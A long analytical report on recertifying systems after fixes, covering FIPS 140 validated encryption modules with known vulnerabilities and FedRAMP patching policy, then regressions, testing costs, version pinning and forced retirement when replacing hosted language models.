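A newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa, already works partly in this way. Europe now accepts it as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 (EUR-Lex, 2025). A computer calculates the best advice for each situation in advance and stores the results in large tables, which stay fixed in flight. To correct bad advice, engineers adjust the goals or the model of how aircraft behave, recalculate the tables and test them on simulated encounters. One adjustment can change the advice in many situations, including some where the old advice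 was right.

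## Validated encryption software with known vulnerabilities

US government agencies may use only government-validated encryption software to protect sensitive data, and they must also patch known vulnerabilities. When someone finds a flaw in a validated version, an agency may be unable to obey both rules because the patched version is not yet validated.

### What a certificate covers

A *cryptographic module* is the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and creates keys for a larger product. The US standard for these modules is FIPS 140, under which the IBM 4758 earned its rating, and the current edition is FIPS 140-3. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

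A vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which checks each algorithm by comparing its outputs with known correct answers and tests the module against the standard's other requirements. NIST and the Canadian centre review the laboratory's report and, if satisfied, issue a certificate for that version on the systems where the laboratory tested it. The certificate stays active for five years and then moves to a "historical" list, according to the *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of the federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which has to decide how to treat old modules in its own testing.

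NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) treats unvalidated encryption as "providing no protection", as if the data were unencrypted. Read literally, this means that a validated module with a known vulnerability counts as protecting data, but loses that status if it is patched and not revalidated.

NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated December 2026) confirms that a patched version of validated software is not itself validated, though the original version keeps its validation. NIST still strongly recommends patching and then having a laboratory test the new version quickly. It leaves the decision to each organisation because the validation programme has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

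Vendors can use a faster route for patches that fix a published vulnerability. *zen or the art of fips certificate maintenance*, by the accredited laboratory atsec, describes how this worked under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2. The laboratory ran only the relevant regression tests, NIST waived its fee, and the certificate kept its expiry date. If more than 30% of the security-relevant material had changed, the vendor needed a new validation. FIPS 140-3 has its own expedited route.

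### A timing leak in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is a free encryption library that many other products contain. *Timing side-channel in ECDSA signature computation* (Mraz, 2025) announced a flaw, CVE-2024-13176, in how OpenSSL produced ECDSA digital signatures. Each signature uses a new secret number. For some of these numbers, the signing time differed by about 300 nanoseconds, and an attacker who could measure the difference might recover the private key. The attacker would need access to the same computer or a very fast connection to it, so the OpenSSL project rated the flaw as low severity.

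| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenSSL begins the validation that ends with version 3.1.2 |
| 4 September 2024 | Two people at the software company Red Hat report the flaw |
| 20 January 2025 | OpenSSL announces the flaw and publishes corrected code |
| 11 March 2025 | NIST validates version 3.1.2, which still has the flaw |
| 9 October 2025 | OpenSSL announces that it has submitted version 3.5.4, which has the fix |
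| 14 January 2026 | NIST validates another company's module with the fix |
| 17 March 2026 | That company starts moving its customers to the new module |
| August 2026 | OpenSSL's version 3.5.4 is still under review |

NIST validated OpenSSL 3.1.2 seven weeks after its developers announced a flaw in it. NIST's *Certificate #4985* (2025) remains active until March 2030. The validation had started in 2022 (OpenSSL, 2025), and restarting it for a low-severity flaw would have made customers wait longer for any version validated to FIPS 140-3.

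The validated fix came from Chainguard, a company that sells ready-made software packages. NIST's *Certificate #5132*, dated 359 days after the announcement, covers Chainguard's module, which is based on OpenSSL 3.4.0. Chainguard must have added the fix itself, because OpenSSL's own 3.4.0 has the leak. Ledkov and Hubbard write in *Owning the boundary* that the module also fixes two older flaws. Another vendor may have had a corrected module validated sooner.

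Approval took up only part of that year. OpenSSL could have sent a patched 3.1 release through the expedited route, but in August 2026 its list of validated versions still showed only 3.1.2 for FIPS 140-3. It submitted the newer 3.5.4 instead, and announced the submission almost nine months after publishing the fix (OpenSSL, 2025). Because the flaw was low-severity, this was a reasonable way to avoid paying for two rounds of tests. Boeing made a similar choice when it held the 737 MAX alert until the next planned release.

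Ledkov and Hubbard, whose company sells an alternative, complain that companies that build on someone else's module cannot influence when its owner resubmits it. Even a validated fix can bring more paperwork. Chainguard's *CMVP Certification Upgrades with FIPS 140-3* warns customers that a new certificate number alone may require additional compliance reviews.

### The same security key with and without approval

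Yubico makes small hardware keys that people use to log in. It sells an ordinary version and a FIPS version for government and regulated industries, so its response to one flaw allows an unusually direct comparison between the two.

On 19 April 2024, the security company NinjaLab told Yubico about a flaw in chipmaker Infineon's encryption library, which Yubico used in its security keys. Someone with physical possession of a security key and specialised equipment could copy the private keys stored on it. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate. Yubico began shipping ordinary security keys with its own library on 21 May 2024, about a month after the report, so it had probably already been working on the replacement. NIST validated the corrected FIPS version on 22 May 2026, two years after the corrected ordinary keys began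 shipping (NIST, *Certificate #5291*, 2026).

Yubico was still selling the old FIPS version in December 2025. Its shop page, *YubiKey 5 FIPS Series*, offered keys with firmware 5.4, which has the flaw, and advertised them as "FIPS 140-2 validated". Buyers who needed a certificate got the vulnerable key, even though a fixed key without one had been on sale for 19 months.

This is the clearest sign so far of approval delaying a finished fix, but a small patch might have taken less than two years. Yubico had replaced a whole library and submitted the new firmware with many added features, such as room for four times as many passkeys. The firmware also had to meet the newer standard, because NIST had stopped taking new FIPS 140-2 modules in September 2021. Yubico offered "release candidate" keys to organisations willing to use them before validation.

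Yubico could not repair keys already in use because nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware, so approval was not the obstacle. Yubico says it forbids updates because they can introduce new vulnerabilities. It ran no replacement programme, so owners of either version had to buy a new key or keep the old one safe.

### FedRAMP's preference for patches

FedRAMP is the US programme that reviews the security of commercial cloud services for federal agencies. Until 2025 it expected providers to use validated encryption modules, while other federal rules required them to patch. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) proposed a way to resolve this conflict. It cited CISA's finding that 42% of the vulnerabilities attackers are known to use are exploited on the day of disclosure, and 75% within 28 days. A provider that waited a year for a validated patch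 would be exposed for most of the dangerous period.

FedRAMP's board approved the policy on 16 January 2025, four days before OpenSSL announced its timing leak. FedRAMP (2025) distinguishes two series of releases that a provider can follow. An *update stream* contains the newest patched releases of a module, validated or not. A *validated module stream* contains only validated releases, even if newer patches exist. FedRAMP generally prefers the update stream when the validated version has a known vulnerability. It adds that keeping an old module often leaves other parts of the operating system out of date too.

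Providers take on several duties in return:

- They assess the risks and record in their security plan which stream they follow by default.
- They list every module, its version and its purpose, and report the versions to FedRAMP and agencies in their regular monitoring data.
- They install an update promptly if it would remove a known vulnerability and installing it is feasible. Otherwise they file a plan for dealing with the vulnerability.
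- If they follow an update stream, they keep proof that each new major version went to the validation programme within six months of its release.
- They describe their validation status in NIST's approved terms and avoid vague phrases such as "FIPS compliant".

Independent assessors check the records. If a provider uses an unvalidated module that is not part of a validated module's update stream, it must also file a plan to move to a validated module or the update stream of one.

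The six-month rule sets a deadline for submitting a version for validation but not for completing the validation, and smaller releases have no deadline. A provider can therefore run unvalidated code for as long as the review lasts. It also depends on the module's vendor to make the submission.

FedRAMP allows an exception when the vulnerable module poses less risk than the unvalidated one, for example because something else already blocks the attack. The provider considers how serious the flaw is, how sensitive the data is and how likely the new version is to pass validation. For the timing leak, OpenSSL suggests not using the module for ECDSA signatures where an attacker could be operating in the same data centre. A company with its own data centre could follow that advice, but a public cloud rents machines in the same data centre to many unrelated customers, so its operator would usually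 do better to install the patch.

### The 2026 rules and the expiry of old certificates

FedRAMP replaced this policy with shorter rules in June 2026. They already apply to new applicants under its newer certification route, 20x, and will apply to other providers from January 2027, with a grace period. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), providers "may", "should" or "must" use validated modules or their update streams to protect federal customers' data, depending on the class of their certification. Even providers that "must" comply can use an update stream. Every provider has to document its modules and state whether each is validated or part of an update stream.

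The new module rules don't repeat the six-month deadline, but they require the original module to have an *active* validation. A vendor that never submits newer code will therefore eventually lose that status for its whole update stream. This limit is much looser because a certificate lasts five years.

On 5 October 2026, FedRAMP added a note excluding new algorithms from the update stream. If a module's next release fixes a flaw and also adds a new signature method, the provider can install the release for the fix, but the new method is excluded because it has never been validated. Without this limit, a vendor could get a module validated for one algorithm and then add others without review.

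The active-validation condition became harder to meet in September 2026. NIST allowed agencies to use FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems until 21 September and then moved the certificates to the historical list. Many replacements were not ready. FedRAMP reported that 285 FIPS 140-3 modules were in review and another 234 were in laboratory testing in July 2026. NIST had tried to ease the backlog in 2024 with two-year interim validations for modules submitted before that year.

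The queue seems to have been getting shorter. Copies of NIST's public list in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) show 244 modules on 25 July and 201 on 7 September. These counts differ somewhat from FedRAMP's. Not every module on the list is waiting for NIST, since the laboratory or the vendor may have to take the next step, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*.

FedRAMP gave providers three options for a FIPS 140-2 module whose successor was still awaiting validation, but said it "cannot and will not help you make a decision". Providers could switch to another module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep the historical module, or adopt the successor before it was validated. A provider that chose either of the last two had to record an open vulnerability, even if the code had no known flaw.

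One benefit of expiry dates is that a vendor that would otherwise leave an old certificate in place has to submit newer code to keep selling to the government. But when many certificates expire on the same day, vendors submit their renewals at around the same time, and an urgent fix may have to compete with routine renewals for reviewers' time.

### Could an unvalidated patch weaken encryption?

The main objection to update streams is that programmers can easily break encryption code when they change it. A fix for one bug can introduce another that exposes every key, and testing laboratories exist partly to catch such mistakes.

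OpenSSL's history gives some support to the worry that updates can introduce new vulnerabilities. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 87 vulnerabilities published since version 3.0.0 came out. One first appeared in version 3.0.4, which nobody had validated, and OpenSSL removed it in 3.0.5. Another, which makes the software read memory it should not, affects only the module in the 3.6 series. Organisations that stayed on an older validated version avoided both.

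OpenSSL has since fixed five vulnerabilities in the module, including the timing leak, and all five probably affect version 3.1.2. OpenSSL offers a workaround for each, so a careful operator could keep the old version fairly safely. An operator who doesn't read about the workarounds would be better off with the patched release.

Validation also misses some of the most important flaws. The older YubiKey module received its certificate in May 2021, according to sec-certs' *YubiKey 5 Cryptographic Module*, three years before NinjaLab reported the flaw. Both this flaw and OpenSSL's leak let an attacker learn a key by observing the device or computer as it runs. The signatures were correct, so comparing them with known answers would not have revealed either flaw. The newer certificates for OpenSSL, Chainguard and Yubico all mark "non-invasive security", the part of the standard that covers such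 attacks, as not applicable. If a patch introduced a new leak of this kind, revalidation might not catch it.

The objection is stronger when a patch changes the encryption itself. FedRAMP still generally prefers the patch, though it strongly prefers algorithms that have passed NIST's automated tests. Some vendors are more cautious. Bouncy Castle (2025), a maker of encryption libraries, tells users they can install patched versions "as long as the cryptographic functions remain unchanged". Under that condition, a provider might have to leave out the fix for a flaw in the signing code, such as the timing leak.

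### Has patching become faster?

Vendors have changed what they offer. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, used to sell both strictly validated packages and patched ones. It froze the strict packages when it submitted them for validation, so they could already contain unpatched vulnerabilities when NIST certified them (Coggill, 2025). Canonical had kept them for customers under strict regimes such as FedRAMP's. Less than three weeks after the new policy, it announced that it would phase them out and direct all customers to the patched packages. Bouncy Castle started its update stream in August 2025, citing the policy.

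These announcements show that the old rule had kept some customers on unpatched software and that fixes are now easier to get, but not how soon providers install them. There seems to be no published comparison of patching times before and after January 2025. FedRAMP could make one, since providers have to report their module versions in their monitoring data.

Unmitigated Risk's blog post *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* gives a more pessimistic figure: 324 of 415 modules validated under FIPS 140-3 (78%) had no recorded public update after their first validation. But many of these certificates are recent, some modules may have had no flaw to fix, and patches that a vendor ships through an update stream don't appear in NIST's records until the vendor resubmits. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many customers run vulnerable code.

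In a comment on the post, Peter Hesse writes that vendors leave bugs unfixed because changing the code means paying for a new validation and waiting a year or more. He suggests that NIST run its automated algorithm tests after every bug fix and publish how much each product differs from its validated version. That would also help buyers tell neglected modules from frequently patched ones.

### Why this is harder with an AI model

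FedRAMP can let providers patch encryption software before it is revalidated partly because encryption tests have definite right answers. A correct implementation of an encryption algorithm produces output that other software can decrypt or check. Once a vendor has connected its software to NIST's test server, it can repeat the tests automatically for each release. AI developers can automate tests too, but a model that answers 10,000 test questions correctly may still fail on the next one, and many requests have no single right answer.

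Validated modules can also be small. OpenSSL keeps the validated code separate from the rest of the library, so only nine of the 87 vulnerabilities on its list are definitely inside the module. An operator can fix most of the others without changing the code NIST validated. Hardware buyers benefit less, because the vendor often locks the surrounding code into the same firmware.

A regulator could draw a similar boundary around an AI model's weights and let the developer change the filters, user interface and other software around them without recertification. This would speed up fixes for ordinary coding mistakes. But when a model gives a wrong diagnosis or dangerous advice, the fault is usually in the weights. Canonical tries to show that its patches leave the approved functions unchanged, but a developer could not show this for a retrained model, because retraining could alter any of its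 answers.

FedRAMP's 2025 timetable would be easier to copy. A medical device's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers only planned changes, whereas FedRAMP let providers install an unplanned fix at once. It still required an outside review of major versions to begin within six months. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to urgent fixes, with a record of which version each customer is running. A bad fix could do harm for months before a reviewer saw it, so the developer would need to keep the old version ready and watch closely for regressions.

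Customers would still have to check the new model, because a retrained language model may format its answers differently or refuse requests it used to handle. A website that installs a patched encryption module, by contrast, can expect its visitors' browsers to accept the new signatures as they accepted the old ones.

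## What changes when a language model is replaced by its successor

Most companies that build products on a language model can switch to a newer one without anyone's approval. The provider usually runs the model on its own computers and the company's software sends requests to it, so switching can mean changing one name in the code. Customers usually can't change a model's weights, so a newer model is often the only real fix for a flaw in them. But revalidating a product with the new model can take months.

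### Why a better model can break a product

Developers steer a model with a *prompt*, the instructions their software sends with each request, which they reword until the model behaves as they want. A *parser*, ordinary code that runs afterwards, extracts the answer from the model's reply. The product may also have safety checks, such as a filter that detects refusals by their wording. Developers fit all of this to how the tested model behaves. A more accurate successor may put an extra sentence before the answer, which makes the parser fail, or refuse in words the filter doesn't detect.

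OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* describes several such changes. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question instead of making an assumption. That may suit someone at a keyboard, but an unattended overnight job could stall. The model also tends to use lists and tables. Some applications also need new code because GPT-6 Astra can use outside tools only through one of OpenAI's two main interfaces.

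OpenAI said GPT-5.6 brought improvements "with minimal changes to the underlying harness", meaning the software around the model. Prompts sometimes carry over well too. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model improved another model's performance on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4% in accuracy when tuned prompts were moved between models on a test of logical inference.

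The wording of a prompt can also affect how much an upgrade breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used Google's Gemini Flash models to grade search results. Moving from version 2.5 to 3.5 caused regressions in 4.8% of cases with one prompt and 11.5% with another. With the first prompt, the smaller step from 3.7 to 3.8 caused regressions in 2.3% of cases.

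### Fifty runs for every item

A new model can score higher on average than its predecessor and still do worse on many individual items. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for such regressions across the OpenAI models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 items from public benchmarks: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. To switch models, they changed only the model's name in each request, as a developer making a quick upgrade would.

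Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. To distinguish real changes from chance, Xu and Wu ran every item 50 times on each model. Suppose a prompt succeeds 45 times out of 50 with the old model and 30 times out of 50 with the new one. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would appear about once in a thousand comparisons. With ten runs per model, the same success rates would give nine successes and six, a gap that would appear by chance about three times in ten.

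With hundreds of items, a few differences will look real by chance. Xu and Wu therefore tightened the test so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the changes it flagged would be false alarms. They also ignored any change smaller than 20 percentage points. As a check, they pooled each item's results from two models, randomly reassigned them between the models, and repeated the analysis. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no "reliable" changes.

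| Upgrade | Items | Change in average score (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge (500) | +2.3 | 41 | 25 |
| | Mathematics (100) | +7.3 | 17 | 6 |
| | Instructions (300) | +1.9 | 34 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge (500) | +1.4 | 38 | 22 |
| | Mathematics (100) | −4.1 | 9 | 15 |
| | Instructions (300) | −3.9 | 20 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge (500) | +3.8 | 54 | 24 |
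| | Mathematics (100) | +3.2 | 10 | 5 |
| | Instructions (300) | −2.0 | 32 | 40 |

In every comparison, some results improved and others got worse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, but performance reliably worsened on 25 of the 300 prompts (8.3%) and reliably improved on 34 (11.3%). The changes on another 74 were too uncertain to classify. A company that relied on prompts like those 25 would have ended up with a worse product after the upgrade.

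GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the instruction-following benchmark's strict measure, which requires a reply to meet the instruction exactly. On the loose measure, which allows certain differences in surface formatting, Sol scored only 0.04 points lower, so almost all of the strict-score drop came from formatting. A person reading the replies might notice little difference, but a parser that needs an exact format would fail more often.

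These figures don't give the regression rate for a typical product. Xu and Wu tried 11 benchmarks and chose ones with many items that the models answered correctly only some of the time, since an item that every model always gets right can't show the effect of an upgrade. On the popular MMLU-Pro benchmark, only two of 30 trial items were useful in this way. A product whose requests are easy for both models would probably see fewer regressions. Public benchmarks also don't test a company's own rules. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance* that a model can top a coding benchmark and still break a financial company's formatting rules.

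A new model can do better than its predecessor on public tests but worse on business tasks. In *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (July 2026), Toloka, a vendor with its own benchmark, tested models on 711 simulated requests for businesses such as airlines and logistics firms. A model passed only if it left the company's database exactly right. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of AI agents, but the GPT-5.6 models scored 3.7 to 8.7 points lower than GPT-5.5 on Toloka's tasks. Across four comparisons, Toloka counted 123 cases where GPT-5.5 solved a task in at least four of five runs and a GPT-5.6 model solved it at most once, and 30 cases of the reverse.

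More than half of those 123 failures involved an unnecessary extra action or a wrong value. In one, the model correctly calculated a refund of $662 but then paid $697. Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, so unseen changes in how OpenAI ran the models could explain part of the drop. The drop is also unusual, because all 11 other upgrades that Toloka checked improved the score.

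### What careful testing costs

Xu and Wu's study took 135,000 calls, which used about 65 million input tokens (pieces of words) and 165 million output tokens. At the list prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, those calls would cost roughly $8,900, less than a third of the FDA's fee for a 510(k). A company comparing two models on 300 prompts, ten times each, would make 6,000 calls, which would cost under $400 if its prompts resembled those in the instruction-following test. Tasks in which the model takes many steps would cost more.

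Running each item once takes even less computation, but it misses many real changes and flags many items without a confirmed one. Xu and Wu picked one run per item at random for each model and looked for answers that changed from right to wrong. These single runs caught only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions. They also flagged 88 items with no confirmed regression, including eight that had reliably improved. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar pattern in small open models. Single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the items they flagged had not reliably changed.

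Cacioli suggests that three runs per item may be enough for fairly stable scores, but three runs are too few to confirm that any single item has regressed. Even a drop from three right answers to none would happen by luck about one time in ten under Xu and Wu's test. A company could run every item a few times as a first pass, then repeat only those that seem to have regressed.

Computing probably accounts for less of the cost of recertification than the labor of writing realistic test cases, deciding what counts as a correct answer and fixing whatever fails.

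### How two companies changed models

Tursio sells a search tool that turns a business user's question into a database query. It built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in 2023 and adjusted its prompts until every test passed. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the same prompts, 98% of the tests passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Since the old model already had a perfect score, a new one could only match it or score lower.

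Even a small failure rate matters for this product because each question triggers an average of 33 calls to a model. If one call in a thousand failed, and any failure spoiled the answer, about 3% of questions would go wrong. The newer models used column names that were not in the database and left out sorting that the user had implied but not stated. GPT-4.5-preview also returned replies in formats that the parser couldn't read.

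Tripathi and colleagues fixed the problems on GPT-4.1 by spelling out in the prompts what the old model had guessed. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and all the tests passed again. For later model changes, they assembled 110 questions based on customers' real use, at three levels of difficulty. They run these on a new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. Then they run the product's ordinary tests.

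Tursio's first migration took about two months, and the company says this method cuts the work to about two weeks. If labour is most of the cost of an upgrade, then under the release-interval model Tursio could sensibly upgrade about twice as often. But Tripathi and colleagues do not break down the time, and some of the saving must come from experience and from prompts that are already more explicit.

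Verint, which provides software for customer-service centres, had an easier time with its prompts. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million questions a month. The team rejected two candidates that couldn't reliably produce the XML format the product needs. A third, Qwen3-32B, had similar trouble until the team added examples to its prompt.

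To save labour, Casey and colleagues had another language model grade the answers, after checking its grades against human grades for 121 answers. On Verint's own questions, it accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. They corrected for these errors statistically, and they can reuse the human grades when they test other models. They chose Qwen3-32B as the main replacement, estimating that its accuracy on Verint's questions was about 10 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a plausible range of 4 to 16. For another candidate, they tried five rewritten prompts and found none clearly better than the original.

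Verint's model only has to answer from documents it is given, which may be why its prompt carried over so well. Both companies moved because the provider was withdrawing the old model. Their accounts therefore show what revalidation involves, but not whether its cost would have kept them on a flawed version if they could have stayed.

### Ways to make replacement cheaper

Tursio's 110 questions are a *regression suite*, a fixed set of tests that developers rerun after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that such suites include past failures and check for weakened refusals and leaks of private data. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, proposes blocking an update until it passes tests for each kind of risk. In exploratory trials, such targeted tests exposed regressions that did not show up in overall scores.

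Developers can also choose which tests to run first. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) sorts related tests into groups, runs a few from each group on the changed system, and uses the results to predict which groups contain regressions. On systems that repair software bugs, this method beat a random order at every testing budget tried. It saves computing time, but someone still has to write the tests.

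A company can also run the old and new models side by side and keep sending the old one any requests that the new one may answer worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests ways to predict which answers will get worse, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far the two models disagree. No signal worked best for every task or update. The paper demonstrates the routing only as a proof of concept on small open models, and many of the signals rely on internal data that closed models don't expose.

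Sending requests back to the old model works only while that model is available. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that four in five migrations from retired models in open-source applications happened after the model had become unavailable. Sending requests back also limits the benefit of upgrading, because those requests are still exposed to the old model's known flaws.

In a *staged release*, a company sends a small share of its traffic to the new model and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Toloka recommends this and keeping the old model ready for a rollback, but reports no results for either. Suppose a new model introduced errors into 1% of answers at a service as large as Verint's. A month's trial on 1% of the traffic would affect about 530 answers, compared with 53,000 in a full release. The company would still have to notice the errors, and some, such as a refund that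 is $35 too high, would be hard to spot.

Model developers could reduce the problem at its source by training a new model to preserve the old one's correct answers. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on for the new model. They trained it to match the new model where the add-on predicted the next piece of text correctly, and to match the old model elsewhere. When they updated Llama 1 to Llama 2 on a language-understanding test, the share of questions that went from right to wrong fell from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, which probably explains part of the drop, since a model that makes fewer mistakes overall tends to make fewer on questions the old model got right.

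The method helped much less when the new model was already far better than the old one. In one such update, regressions rose from 3.1% to 3.3%. *FlipGuard* (2024) applies a similar idea to training on human preferences, keeping the new model close to the old one only where the new model's answers would otherwise get worse. Echterhoff and colleagues worked with small open models adapted to single tasks, and there seems to be no published test of such training on a leading commercial model.

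Compatibility training could also carry a known flaw into the new version. When the add-on gives a wrong answer, Echterhoff and colleagues train it towards the old model's answer, even if that is also wrong, because users may have learned to work around familiar mistakes. A developer replacing a model to remove a flaw would have to exclude the old model's answers on that subject from the training.

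## Pinned language models and forced retirement

Tursio and Verint changed models because their providers were withdrawing the old ones. A company that uses a language model hosted by a provider can avoid revalidation by keeping the model it has already tested, but only until the provider withdraws it. By contrast, an American airline can still fly with the old TCAS logic, and a YubiKey keeps its firmware for life.

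### Snapshots, aliases and pins

A *snapshot* is a dated, fixed version of a model, such as the GPT-4o version dated 20 November 2024. An *alias* is a name that the provider can switch from one model to another. For example, OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved it to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026, according to the company's *Changelog*, and recommends other models for production use. *Pinning* means configuring an application to call one snapshot rather than whichever version is newest.

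Companies pin a model version so that their test results stay valid. Pinning also lets developers rule out a model change if a product starts giving worse answers, and look for the cause in their own code. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) classify the use of a moving alias as a coding fault. They advise developers to name a fixed version, record it with each run, and replace it only through change control.

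Regulated companies have a further reason to pin a model version. US rules on electronic records in drug manufacturing (21 CFR Part 11) require companies to validate the computer systems that keep those records. In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, telling banks to validate models and material changes to them. It is less clear how far such expectations apply to a general-purpose language model. Neither document forbids upgrades, but a company that has to show which version it tested can't easily do so if it uses an alias that moves to new versions.

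A model's name doesn't always show whether it is pinned. Anthropic used to put dates in the names of its snapshots and offer undated aliases, which moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. In October 2025 Anthropic advised companies to use the dated names in production. But since the Claude 4.6 models, an undated name such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" also refers to a fixed snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.

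Google's model names are less reliable. Google says its stable models "usually don't change" and gives two weeks' notice by email before it moves a "latest" alias. In May 2025, about a month after releasing a preview model with a date in its name, Google pointed that name to a newer version.

### How long a pin lasts

*Retirement* is the date on which a provider stops serving a model. Providers promise different amounts of notice:

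| Provider | Usual minimum notice | Recent example | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 for specialised models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days | Often go to another model |

OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. This three-month notice is half what it promises for generally available models. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gives no reason for this shutdown in its retirement schedule. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a poster complains of a shutdown "without required notice".

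Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also gives each current model a date before which the company does not expect to retire it. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, keeps generally available models for at least a year after launch and gives at least 60 days' notice of retirement. The same model can therefore have different retirement dates depending on who sells it.

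Google has recently started redirecting requests for some retired models to their successors. On 8 October 2026 it withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after its release, and sent requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. Google's changelog shows no earlier notice. Applications that had pinned the old model kept running, but on a model their developers might never have tested. Even the small step from 3.7 to 3.8 had caused some regressions in the search-grading test.

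Google kept the Gemini 2.5 models available for longer but retired them on short notice. In September 2026 it wrote that they were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them until further notice. Six weeks later it gave customers 29 days to leave Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Requests for 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash and are billed at 3.8 Flash prices. Some requests may fail because the newer model no longer accepts some of the old settings. Customers of Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, got 14 days' notice that their requests will move to another model on 15 December.

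Redirecting requests avoids an outage, and it may remove a flaw from products whose owners would never have fixed it. But it defeats the purpose of pinning a model. A company that must validate its system might prefer an error message, because an error would show that the model is gone. Google says its separate cloud platform typically returns an error for a retired model.

### Old models in production

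Many companies keep older models in service while they can. For *State of AI Engineering*, Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, analysed usage data from more than a thousand of its customers. In March 2026, 22% of them used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that still appeared in more of the recorded requests than any other model, and 19% used Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about six months old.

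The same organisations adopted new models quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of them in its first month. More than 70% used three or more models, and Datadog suggests that companies are quick to test new releases but slow to retire models that already work.

These figures don't show why a company kept GPT-4o. An old model can be good enough for a task like sorting emails, so replacing it would bring little benefit. Datadog also doesn't report which customers had pinned a snapshot or knew of a flaw in the model they used. Its customers tend to take software performance seriously, so companies in general may be slower to switch models.

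### Four in five moves came after the shutdown

Retirement dates make it possible to check whether developers replace models in time. For *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim of Myongji University in Seoul searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for *commits* (saved changes) that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each commit has a date and a short message, and Kim searched the messages for the names of retired models together with words such as "migrate" and "deprecated".

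The search found 22,555 commits from 2024 to September 2026. Kim removed those that seemed to move towards a retired model and matched the rest to the providers' published dates. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down.

Keyword searches can return false matches, so two graduate researchers separately read a sample of 300 commits, with 50 from before the shutdown and 50 from after it for each provider. They agreed that only 62% were moves away from a retired model. Many of the others updated documentation or lists of available models. False matches were more common before the shutdown, so correcting for them raised the estimated share of late moves from 72% to 82%, with a plausible range of 79–84%.

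The median commit came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the commits made after the shutdown, 27% came within a month of it and 55% within three months.

A late commit doesn't always mean that a product had stopped working, since the developer may have stopped using the model before its shutdown and cleaned up the code afterwards. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late moves as repairs to a live product. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no mention of a failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. If these proportions hold for the whole collection, roughly a third of all moves were late repairs.

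Late moves made up 89% of the total for Anthropic's models, 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Kim links the difference to Anthropic's shorter notice, but the results for individual retirements are less tidy:

| Retired model or service | Notice | Moves after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
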